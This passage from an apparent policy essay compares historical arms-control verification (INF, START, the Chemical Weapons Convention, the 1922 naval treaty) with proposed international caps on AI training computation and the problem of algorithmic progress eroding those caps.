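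Wiesner's proposal addressed a dispute that had begun in 1946. According to SIPRI's *The politics of verification*, the United States proposed that year to give up control of its nuclear activities in stages, as an international inspection system took effect. Five days later, the Soviet Union proposed to prohibit nuclear weapons first and then work out how to verify the ban. A Soviet ambassador, Semyon Tsarapkin, later compared the American approach to arguing over how to store a bearskin while the bear was still in the woods. Wiesner's scheme would expand inspection and disarmament together, so that neither side had to accept all of the other's demand in advance.

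### Sohn's random zones

Even a small cut raises the question of what inspectors may see. If A scraps 20 missiles in front of them, they know that 20 are gone but not how many A still has. If they also inspect the missiles A keeps, an enemy could learn where to aim. In 1961 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a joint statement of principles for disarmament talks, and immediately disagreed on this point. The American negotiator, John McCloy, wanted to verify the forces that each side kept. His Soviet counterpart, Valerian Zorin, accepted strict control over disarmament but refused control over the remaining armaments.

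Louis Sohn, a Harvard professor of international law, suggested a compromise that Wiesner adopted. Each country would be divided into zones, and inspectors would search only some of them at first. They would choose the zones at each stage in a way the country could not predict, and would have searched the whole country by the end of the reductions.

Choosing zones at random gives a partial search much of the deterrent effect of a full one. Suppose a country has ten zones and inspectors open them one at a time in random order. The table shows the chance that they have opened at least one zone with hidden missiles.

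| Zones opened | All hidden missiles in one zone | Hidden missiles spread over three zones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% |
| 3 | 30% | 71% |
| 5 | 50% | 92% |
| 8 | 80% | 100% |

A country that cheats does best to put its whole force in one zone, but then the whole force is exposed if that zone is drawn. An honest country that has opened three of its ten zones has kept the military sites in the other seven secret. Wiesner noted that inspectors don't need to find every hidden missile, as long as they are very likely to find at least one when there are many.

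The figures assume that inspectors find whatever is in an open zone and that nobody can move missiles out before the inspectors arrive. Inspectors would need to watch the roads and airfields around a zone from the moment they chose it, and keep watching the zone after searching it, or the country could hide missiles there later.

### Four objections

A long schedule gives a dishonest state time to prepare. It could comply for eight years while it built a secret factory, then break out when its rival was weakest. A ban on a single date would not remove this danger, because governments can also prepare while they negotiate. If inspection grows with the cuts, inspectors have the same years to look for the factory. But a state that can evade them still benefits from the delay. If it hid five missiles a year, it would have 50 after a decade, which is a good reason to keep legal forces well above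 zero until inspectors can rule out a reserve of that size.

Early steps may also require no sacrifice. If A begins by scrapping bombers it was about to retire, a sincere government and a cheat would both comply, so B's estimate that A is sincere should stay at 50%. India's proposed opium baseline had a similar defect, since by China's figures the first cut would not have reduced imports. Such steps are still useful for testing procedures and finding mistakes in the declared numbers, but they should not count as evidence of good intentions. The agreement could make the first step a sacrifice by letting B choose which of A's bombers to scrap.

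A party might leave once it has what it wants, but it gains little by leaving if the cuts are equal. If A leaves after the fifth of the ten cuts above, each side has 50 missiles and has gained 50 points. The danger comes from making the cuts in an uneven order. If A spends the first two years scrapping the weapons B fears most, and B's matching cuts come in years four and five, B can leave in year three with a large advantage. Principles submitted to the UN Disarmament Commission in 1952 therefore called for forces to stay balanced throughout the reduction as well as at the end.

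Leaving an agreement can also become harder over time. Chisik (1998) models trade agreements in which countries gradually specialise and invest in capacity suited to trading with each other. These sunk costs make defecting later more damaging, so cooperation starts slowly and then deepens. A disarming state might convert its missile factories and retrain their workers, which would slow any return to missile production. The comparison with trade holds only partly, because exporters lose income when an agreement breaks down, while a state that rearms may gain power.

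The most serious objection to reducing AI capabilities in steps is that they may grow faster than the schedule cuts them. Suppose an agreement lowers permitted training computation by 10% of the baseline each year, while algorithmic progress halves the computation needed for a given capability every year. After one year, developers may use 90% of the original computation, but it achieves as much as 180% did before. The permitted amount achieves as much as 16 times the baseline did after five years, and about 51 times after eight. The danger would therefore grow for most of the decade even if every party complied.

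To keep the capability constant at that rate, the parties would have to halve the remaining computation every year. That is a much larger first step than the 26% that the worked example could support. With monthly steps, each side would risk far less at a time, and cutting about 5.6% of what remains each month would still halve the total in a year. But inspectors would have to finish their checks every month. If they couldn't, the parties would have to choose between steps small enough to be safe and steps large enough to keep the capability constant.

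## Destroying weapons on a timetable: missiles and chemical weapons

Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles on a fixed schedule between 1988 and 1991, while officers from the other side watched. It was the first agreement between the two countries to reduce their nuclear arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. Two larger agreements followed in the 1990s. The START treaty reduced long-range nuclear forces in stages, and the Chemical Weapons Convention set a timetable for its members to destroy their chemical weapons.

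### The missile treaty of 1987

President Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in December 1987, and it took effect on 1 June 1988. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries had to destroy those with ranges up to 1,000 kilometres within 18 months, and the rest within three years.

The treaty also set an interim limit on the longer-range group before its elimination. After 29 months, each side could keep missiles in this group carrying no more than 200 warheads in total. The treaty text, in the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*, counts every missile as carrying the maximum number of warheads for its type, so inspectors could apply the limit without looking inside a nose cone. The Soviet SS-20 counted as three warheads and the American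 Pershing II as one, so the limit allowed 66 SS-20s or 200 Pershing IIs.

The two governments first exchanged the number of missiles and launchers at every site, with maps, photographs and the dimensions of each type, and they updated the figures every six months. Harahan (1993), in *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, an official history of the American inspection agency, reports that the Soviet Union declared 1,846 missiles at 130 sites and the United States 846 at 31. Both had to reach zero, so the Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many. Until a missile was destroyed, it had to stay at a declared site or be in transit between two of them, so a satellite photograph of an SS-20 anywhere else would have been evidence of a violation.

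In July and August 1988, inspectors compared the lists with what they found at the sites. After landing in Moscow, a ten-person American team waited at least four hours before naming the site it wanted to inspect. The Soviets then had nine hours to take the team there. The first team, led by Marine Corps officer Lawrence Kelley, chose an SS-20 base in Byelorussia. The base commander briefed the inspectors, who then counted the missiles. They were allowed to look inside any building, vehicle or container large enough to hold one. They finished in about eight of the 24 hours allowed, and both sides signed a report of the count.

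Inspectors also watched the destruction at designated sites. Crews burned, blew up, crushed or cut apart the missiles, and each side could dispose of up to 100 by launching them. The owners first removed the nuclear warheads and guidance systems, which they could keep, so the treaty required them to destroy the means of delivery but not the nuclear material. Crews destroyed the last SS-20 in May 1991, about three weeks before the deadline.

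Each side could also make short-notice visits: 20 a year at first, then 15, then 10, or 185 in total over 13 years. Continuing them for ten years after the last missile was gone was one of the remedies for the last-step problem. Roland Lajoie, the general who ran the American agency, said the system was "not an anytime/anywhere regime." The visits covered only sites that were or had been on the lists.

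### Watching the factory gates

The treaty also banned production, but the ban was hard to verify at the Votkinsk plant near the Urals. The plant had assembled the SS-20 and would continue to assemble the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and left the factory in similar canisters on similar railway wagons, so an SS-20 could have travelled inside an SS-25 canister.

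The negotiators agreed that inspectors would check what left the factory without going inside. Up to 30 American inspectors lived at Votkinsk, watching the gates and patrolling the perimeter day and night. They could weigh and measure any wagon big enough for a banned missile, and use an imaging device to see the length and diameter of the missile in its canister. The differences between the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 were small. The SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 three, and their second stages were 2.87 and 3.07 metres long.

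The inspectors could also choose eight canisters a year to have opened. Suppose the plant shipped 80 canisters in a year and one held an SS-20. Eight random openings would have a 10% chance of finding it. With five hidden missiles the chance would be 42%, and with ten it would be 67%. The openings alone could deter large-scale cheating but not the smuggling of a single missile, so weighing and imaging every suitable wagon mattered.

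The Soviet Union received a matching right at a plant in Magna, Utah, although that plant had stopped making Pershing II motors in 1987. The plant's owner built a two-mile double fence, and every vehicle that could hold a banned missile had to leave by a single road. Between 400 and 500 vehicles entered or left each week, and Soviet inspectors could stop those with cargo larger than a Pershing II's first stage. American officials initially expected the whole inspection and escort operation to need up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year.

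### START and its counting rules

START covered long-range missiles and bombers, which both countries meant to keep in smaller numbers. As with China's poppy fields, a partial cut was harder to check than a complete ban because inspectors had to know the total.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed START in July 1991, but the Soviet Union then broke up, and the treaty did not take effect until December 1994. It required reductions in three stages over seven years.

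| Deadline | Deployed missiles and bombers | Warheads, by the treaty's count | Of these, on ballistic missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1997 | 2,100 | 9,150 | 8,050 |
| December 1999 | 1,900 | 7,950 | 6,750 |
| December 2001 | 1,600 | 6,000 | 4,900 |

The treaty's count differed from the real number of warheads. As in the INF Treaty, each type of missile had an assigned number, and inspectors could look at a few missiles a year to confirm that none carried more warheads than that. A bomber armed only with bombs and short-range missiles counted as one warhead, whatever its load, so 100 bombers with 16 bombs each would add 100 to the total instead of 1,600. An American bomber with long-range cruise missiles usually counted as ten, though it could be equipped to carry twenty.

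This discount was deliberate. Bombers take hours to reach their targets, so the negotiators considered them less useful for a surprise attack and wanted to encourage both sides to rely on them. The discount also meant that a country could comply with a limit of 6,000 while owning considerably more weapons. New START, which took effect in 2011, came closer to a real count by counting the actual warheads on each deployed missile, though it still counted each bomber as one warhead.

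Neither the INF Treaty nor START automatically suspended one side's next cut if the other side missed a cut. A government with a complaint could take it to a joint commission, or give six months' notice and leave the treaty. Frequent checks partly made up for this, because a government whose inspectors saw the other side stop destroying weapons could have stopped destroying its own within days.

### Sixteen years late

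The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997 and gave its members ten years to destroy their stocks. An international body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), verified the destruction. Each owner had to destroy a rising share of its declared stock, starting with 1% within three years. That first stage tested the destruction plants and the inspection procedures while every owner still had almost all its weapons.

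Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and the United States about 28,000, together most of the world's declared total. The table shows when they reached each stage.

| Share destroyed | Original deadline | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | April 2000 | On time | 2003 |
| 20% | April 2002 | On time | 2007 |
| 45% | April 2004 | 2007 | 2009 |
| 100% | April 2007 | 2023 | 2017 |

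The convention allowed the final deadline to be extended to April 2012 at the latest, and both countries missed that date too. Destroying nerve agent safely is much slower than burning a rocket motor. Russia lacked money and needed foreign help to build its plants. In the United States, people who lived near the depots opposed incinerators, and the last two sites had to develop other methods. The American effort took more than 30 years, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. It ended on 7 July 2023, when a plant in Kentucky destroyed a rocket filled with the nerve agent sarin.

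In December 2011, with the final deadline about to pass, the other members voted to let the work continue under closer reporting, with only Iran voting against. The members could be patient because OPCW inspectors watched the destruction and checked the stocks still in storage. The delays were embarrassing, but nobody had reason to think that Russia or the United States was using them to divert weapons it had declared. Without inspectors, a 16-year delay would have looked much more like cheating.

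### What a declaration leaves out

When the United States finished destroying its chemical weapons, OPCW (2023) confirmed that all *declared* stockpiles had been destroyed. Inspectors can check that a declaration is correct by going to the listed places and counting the weapons. To check that it is also complete, they have to search for weapons in places the government has not listed, and finding none there is only weak evidence that none exist.

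The INF Treaty had this problem too. In 1990 it emerged that East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria owned dozens of SS-23s, a type of missile the Soviet Union was destroying. Moscow had supplied them before it signed the treaty and left them off its list, arguing that they belonged to its allies. Inspectors had been visiting declared sites for nearly two years without finding them.

Syria is the most serious case. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which foreign ships carried away by June 2014, and the last of them were destroyed by January 2016. Checking the declared stock was a success, and a fast one for a country at war, but it was only part of the task.

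But OPCW specialists found gaps and contradictions in the declaration, including traces of chemicals that Syria had not listed. Syria amended the declaration repeatedly without resolving their doubts. In April 2017 a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people. A joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible, but the government denied it. After rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, the new government invited the inspectors in. The OPCW then said that more than 100 undeclared sites might have been involved in the chemical weapons programme.

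The convention lets any member demand a challenge inspection for undeclared weapons anywhere in another member's territory, and the inspected state has no right to refuse. Only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's executive council can block the request. The inspected state may cover unrelated equipment and negotiate access to particular rooms, so that an inspection for nerve agent does not expose its other military secrets.

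No OPCW member has ever requested a challenge inspection. A government that did might have to reveal how it had learned of the site, and it would lose credibility if the inspectors found nothing, even if the owner had cleaned up before they arrived. It might also face a demand for an inspection in return. In Syria, the OPCW relied on fact-finding missions and negotiations over the declaration instead. The right to request a challenge inspection may still deter some cheating, but less so if governments expect nobody to use it.

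### How the missile limits ended

INF inspection rights ended on 1 June 2001, but the ban continued (The Jerusalem Post, *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*). In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned ground-launched cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729.

The dispute was about range, which nobody can measure by looking at a missile from outside. The treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly until its fuel ran out. It also allowed tests from a fixed launcher if the missile was not meant for use on land. According to the United States, Russia first flew the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Either test could pass as legal on its own, but together they helped Russia develop a mobile missile with a banned range.

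Russia insisted that the missile's range was below 500 kilometres and put a canister on public display in January 2019. American officials replied that a display could not establish how far the missile flew. Renewed inspections under the old rules would have helped little, since they covered only listed sites, and the gate monitoring had applied to ballistic missiles, not cruise missiles. The United States therefore had to rely on intelligence that it would not fully publish. The treaty's joint commission failed to settle the dispute, and the United States withdrew in August 2019.

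Inspections under New START ended before its limits did. The treaty allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 warheads each, on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine, but promised to respect the ceilings. Satellites could still count missile silos and bombers but not the warheads on each missile, so the warhead limit, which was the most important, became the hardest to check.

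New START expired on 5 February 2026. President Vladimir Putin had offered to observe its limits for another year if the United States did the same, but President Donald Trump did not accept and said he wanted a new agreement that included China. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) quotes the responsible American official, Thomas DiNanno, calling a treaty with only one nuclear power "simply inappropriate" given China's build-up and Russia's shorter-range weapons, which New START did not cover.

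The Kremlin said that American and Russian negotiators meeting in Abu Dhabi that week had agreed on the need to start arms talks as soon as possible (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026). Nearly eight months later, the Kremlin was still waiting for the talks to begin (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

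On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping of China met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps toward limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Xi left out China's usual condition that the two larger powers first make deep cuts. But Trump said the same morning that the Chinese were asking whether he would give up 2,000 weapons, and that doing so would be hard for him.

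### Why verified agreements are uncommon

Inspectors could check these weapons largely because of their physical properties. A missile is a separate object of known size, so two people can count a row of them and get the same answer. Its destruction is visible and practically irreversible. The factories were large, few and already known to the other side. The same was true of the main chemical weapons depots in the United States and Russia. Checking became much harder when one of these conditions was missing, as with the range of the 9M729 missile or a quantity of sarin small enough to hide in an ordinary building.

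The political conditions have been less common. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) classifies 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021, using a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. Nearly 40% had no oversight, and others relied on consultation or self-reporting by states. States reached 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s, one of which was New START.

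These numbers come from a two-day research event and depend on how the team classified each agreement. The zero for the 2000s is questionable because a 2006 treaty made Central Asia a nuclear-weapon-free zone and requires its members to accept international nuclear inspections. But the decline since the 1990s is too large for a few such cases to explain. Wan and colleagues argue that verification depends on rivals feeling vulnerable to each other's cheating while still trusting each other somewhat, a combination that existed around the end of the Cold War and has since disappeared.

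Some limits have worked without inspectors. In an excerpt in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, the defence analyst Paul Scharre notes that European armies in the Second World War did not use poison gas against enemies who could retaliate with it. He credits fear of retaliation and the simplicity of a complete ban. This kind of restraint can work for a ban on use because an army knows at once when it has been gassed. Limits on production or possession depend much more on inspection, because rivals get no such signal when a state secretly builds or keeps a weapon.

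## Choosing what to count: warship tonnage and training computation

A missile is a separate object, so the negotiators of the INF Treaty had little trouble deciding what to count. Most dangers are harder to count. A good unit is one that both sides can measure with the same result, that rises and falls with the danger, and that is hard to evade by building something just outside the definition. Both sides could get the same result from the START rule for bombers, but the count didn't track the danger, because a bomber armed only with bombs counted as one warhead however many it carried.

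### The naval treaty of 1922

In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a naval conference in Washington by proposing that the United States, Britain and Japan scrap 66 large warships, finished and unfinished. Nearly half were American. The treaty that followed in February 1922, which France and Italy also signed, capped each navy's total tonnage of capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches.

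| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Equivalent in ships of 35,000 tons | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 15 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 15 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 9 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 5 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 5 | 60,000 |

Japan had asked for 70% of the American total. American codebreakers were reading its telegrams and knew it would accept 60%. Japan did accept 60%, in return for a freeze on new fortifications in much of the western Pacific.

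A ship's displacement is the weight of water it pushes aside, which equals the ship's own weight. That weight depends on what is on board, so the negotiators defined a "standard" displacement that included crew, ammunition and stores but not fuel. They also listed ships by name. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites this listing as a precedent for its draft treaty on AI. The names made the reduction easy to check, because a battleship on the scrapping list was a violation if it was still there, just as a poppy field was in a province that had banned poppies.

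The treaty didn't provide for inspectors. The parties promised to tell each other when they laid down a replacement, and otherwise relied on naval attachés, newspapers and the visibility of battleships, which took years to build in shipyards that foreigners could see. These sources were good enough to count battleships but not to estimate their tonnage accurately. A ship 200 metres long, 32 metres wide and 9 metres deep in the water, with a hull that fills 60% of that box, displaces about 35,000 tons. An observer who underestimates the depth by 90 centimetres will underestimate the displacement by 10%. The depth also varies with the fuel on board, which the treaty didn't count towards a ship's tonnage. Several Japanese and Italian cruisers exceeded their limit by a tenth or more.

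The definition of a capital ship was a larger problem. A warship counted as one only if it exceeded 10,000 tons or carried guns larger than 8 inches, and nobody had capped the total tonnage of smaller ships. All five navies therefore began building heavy cruisers of 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns, the largest ships that did not count as capital ships. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed because Britain and the United States could not agree on cruisers. In 1930 the London Naval Treaty capped cruisers, destroyers and submarines for Britain, the United States and Japan, but France and Italy refused these limits. The treaty set separate totals for cruisers with guns of up to 6.1 inches and those with larger guns. Japan then built the Mogami-class cruisers with fifteen 6.1-inch guns each, in mountings that could later take 8-inch guns, and switched to the larger guns after the treaties lapsed.

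Battleship tonnage also measured an older danger. The treaty let the United States and Japan each convert two unfinished capital ships into aircraft carriers instead of scrapping them. The two Japanese conversions, Akagi and Kaga, took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and walked out of talks on a successor in January 1936. The limits expired at the end of that year. Japan's main complaint was about the ratio of tonnage allowed to each country, which a better unit of measurement would not have resolved. Although the treaty had no inspectors, no country secretly built an extra battleship while it was in force.

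### Computation as a unit

Training computation is fairly easy to measure. A developer can calculate the total FLOP of a run before starting it, from the model's size and the amount of data. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives this as a main reason for using computation as the measure. A developer learns what a model can do only after training it, when it may be too late to contain the model.

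Computation needs a definition, as the standard ton did, because chips can calculate with numbers of different precision. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Scher and colleagues would count either the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher, so switching to 8-bit numbers would not let a developer perform more operations under the limit.

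The link between training computation and danger is looser. GPT-5, for example, is more capable than GPT-4.5, although its final training run was probably smaller. MIRI adds that researchers know much less about how computation used after pre-training, or while a model is answering, affects what the model can do. Developers therefore have several ways around a cap on training.

Koopmanschap and Barten tabulate the limits in four proposals: Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, a plan for a "pause button" by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, and the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues.

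| Proposal | Prohibits training runs above | Licenses or monitors runs above | Limit on computing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence above 10^18 FLOP per second, ban above 10^20 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence above 10^17 FLOP per second, ban above 10^19 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None given | None given |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100s, or about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second |

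The strictest ceiling is a thousandth of the loosest. Grok 4's training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would have needed a licence under the first two proposals but was 500 times the last proposal's ceiling. The two speed limits also differ by a factor of ten, so a run that takes months under one could take years under the other.

### The MIRI draft

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would have to report its code, data and expected computation to a central technical body and get written approval from US and Chinese inspectors at the site. The run could use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission, and the coalition could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

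People could keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 that developers had trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, many of which have public weights. But a developer could improve one of these models with more training, so the draft separately caps further training of older models at 10^23 FLOP.

Owners would have to register any cluster above 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, within 120 days and keep it in a monitored facility. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place or connected by fast enough links. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected. The threshold also limits how quickly someone could train a large model on unregistered chips. By the drafters' calculation, 16 H100s running at half their peak speed on 8-bit numbers would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP, where the monitored range begins,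 and two years to perform 10^24, where the prohibited range begins.

Scher and colleagues also describe a phased version of the registration, which would cover clusters above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days, those above 10,000 in the next 30, and smaller ones later. Inspectors could build up their capacity before reaching the smaller clusters, though the owners of those clusters would have more time to hide them.

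These limits are deliberately far below the frontier. MIRI says that nobody knows how much computation it would take to create a dangerous system, and that setting the limits too high could be catastrophic, while setting them too low only loses benefits. The limits also have to allow for a year or two of progress before any agreement takes effect.

The argument that these limits are too low, and that 64 H100s would be a safe limit, assumes that the present frontier is safe and that a tenfold gain in efficiency is a generous allowance. No model the size of Grok 4 has caused a catastrophe, and a cluster of 16 H100s, running at half its peak speed on 16-bit numbers, would need about 2,000 years to repeat Grok 4's training run. Even if methods became ten times as efficient, 64 H100s would still need about 50 years. But the first assumption has been harder to defend since OpenAI found how good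 Astra was at hacking, and the second depends on how quickly methods improve.

Low limits are also hard to enforce. MIRI admits that inspectors probably couldn't reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s, and that a training run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than one of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000. Negotiators may therefore have to choose between a limit they can verify and a lower one they consider safe.

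### A ceiling that has to fall

Suppose better methods divide the computation needed for a given capability by *g* each year. After *t* years, one operation achieves as much as *g*^*t* operations did at the start. If *C*(*t*) is the legal ceiling in year *t*, the largest permitted run has an effective compute of *C*(*t*) × *g*^*t*, measured in operations of the starting date. To hold that constant, the parties need

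*C*(*t*) = *C*(0) ÷ *g*^*t*

The table starts from a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP.

| Yearly improvement (*g*) | Ceiling after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Equivalent monthly cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 9% |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 | 14% |
| 16 | 6.3 × 10^23 | 3.9 × 10^22 | 2.4 × 10^21 | 21% |

An error in estimating *g* compounds each year. If the schedule assumes a threefold yearly improvement and the true rate is sixfold, the largest legal training run will have eight times its original effective compute after three years. If the true rate is 16-fold, it will have about 150 times as much. If the schedule instead assumes 16-fold and the true rate is threefold, the ceiling after three years will be about 150 times lower than necessary, and owners of harmless models will reasonably complain.

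The ceiling also falls toward amounts that anyone could use. It would reach 10^22 FLOP, which 16 H100s can perform in a week, after about six years at *g* = 3, four years at *g* = 6 and two and a half years at *g* = 16. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that if progress continues unabated, limits on computation will eventually become unworkable, for example when a single consumer graphics chip can train a catastrophically dangerous model.

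This is the main reason Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research into better methods. If such restrictions brought *g* close to 1, the ceiling could stay where it was. They also worry about sudden jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is thought to have cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven on its own. A discovery like that could leave a yearly schedule badly out of date within months.

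### How fast methods improve

Estimates of *g* differ widely. The best-known study, by Anson Ho and colleagues in 2024, covered the pre-training of 231 language models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) compares models by their scores on many tests. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, who helped draft the MIRI agreement, examines how quickly models trained with less computation match earlier ones. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews all three and adds its author's guess.

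| Estimate | Central value of *g* | Range | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.7 | 1.8 to 6.3 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 | 1 to 50 | Models at the frontier of capability |
| Scher, 2025 | 16 (median) or about 60 (weighted mean) | 2 to 200, around an overall guess of 20 | Catching up, including post-training, 2023–2025 |
| Epoch AI | 10 | 2 to 50 | All training, as an informal guess |

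*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports a halving time of 8.4 months, which the first row shows converted to a yearly rate.

The uncertainty in the second row comes from how the figure was estimated. Ho and colleagues used scores on 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. Within a family of models trained in the same way, capability rose by about 0.168 units each time the natural logarithm of computation rose by one. Capability at the frontier also rose by 0.297 units a year for reasons other than extra computation. To match that yearly gain with unchanged methods, a developer would have needed *e*^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, times as much computation. But the figure of 0.168 is an average from only 12 models, in three families released by Meta. Calculated separately, the yearly improvement is fourfold and fivefold for two of the families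 and twentyfold for the third.

Scher's estimate is higher mainly because he measured something different, which was how quickly the least computation needed to reach a given level of capability fell once some model had reached it. Later developers have the advantage of knowing that the level can be reached, and they can use an existing model to produce training data for a smaller one. Scher's data are also limited. The yearly reduction ranged from about 2-fold at one level of capability to about 30,000-fold at another. When Scher removed two influential models that a critic had questioned, the mean fell from 57-fold to 44-fold, though the median stayed at 16-fold.

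Which rate matters depends on the negotiators' goal. To stop more people from obtaining a capability that already exists, they would need to use the catch-up rate and lower the ceiling very fast. Followers' shortcuts matter less if the goal is to stop anyone from going beyond today's best models, because there is no stronger model to copy.

All of these rates were measured without a cap on computation. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured gain comes from a few innovations that work better at larger scales. According to Epoch AI's account of the experiments, the transformer's advantage over an older design was about 6-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. On this view, developers have gained more from the same discoveries by building larger models, so a cap would slow algorithmic progress as well as the growth in computation. However,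 the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the paper extends its conclusions to runs 100,000 times larger.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that the causation could run the other way. Researchers may have favoured methods suited to large runs because they expected to do large runs. Under a lasting cap, they might look for methods suited to small ones, as university groups with modest budgets already do. A cap could lower *g* at first and raise it later, so negotiators would be unwise to rely on the initial slowdown lasting.

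Developers also differ in how efficiently they use computation. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that some need up to 61 times as much computation as others to reach the same capability. Over the period it covers, shared improvements in method made models only 7.5 times as efficient. A ceiling that stops an average developer from reaching a given capability might therefore not stop the most efficient one, much as two navies with equal tonnage could have very different gunnery.

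With so much doubt about *g*, I would expect a fixed schedule to go wrong.

Scher and colleagues instead let the technical body's director change the thresholds immediately if delay would be dangerous. The change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both agree to keep it. The monitored runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would help, because inspectors could see whether models of a given size were becoming more capable. But either government could prevent a lower ceiling from lasting beyond 30 days, and the one with better training methods would have a reason to do so.

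### Other units

Each of the alternatives to total FLOP solves one problem and creates another.

| Unit | Advantage | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Inspectors can count them, starting at the factory | Newer chips are faster, and owners can use the same chip for training or inference |
| FLOP per second | Adjusts for faster chips | How long a run lasts, and differences in memory and in the links between chips |
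| Electrical power | Utilities already meter it | More efficient chips, and other heavy users of electricity |
| Measured capability | Closest to the danger | Anything a test fails to reveal, and any danger during training itself |
| Rate of growth | Allows some progress while preventing sudden jumps | The danger already present at the start |

A count of chips ignores differences in their speed, much as a count of warships ignores differences in their weight. Scher and colleagues therefore convert chips into H100-equivalents, which measures them by FLOP per second. Their draft uses total FLOP to define a forbidden run and FLOP per second to decide which clusters inspectors must watch. The naval negotiators had similarly combined tons per fleet, tons per ship and gun size.

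Power is easier to observe from outside. By Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, a facility with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts continuously, but a smelter or a cryptocurrency mine can draw as much. A limit in megawatts would also loosen as chips improved. If a new generation did twice as much work per watt, 10 megawatts would support twice the computation.

A limit on measured capability would avoid the need to estimate *g*, since a model that exceeded the threshold would be illegal however its developer had trained it. But such a limit would come too late, and it would depend on tests that developers can influence. Developers already tune models to score well on popular tests, and under a cap they would have reason to make dangerous models score badly.

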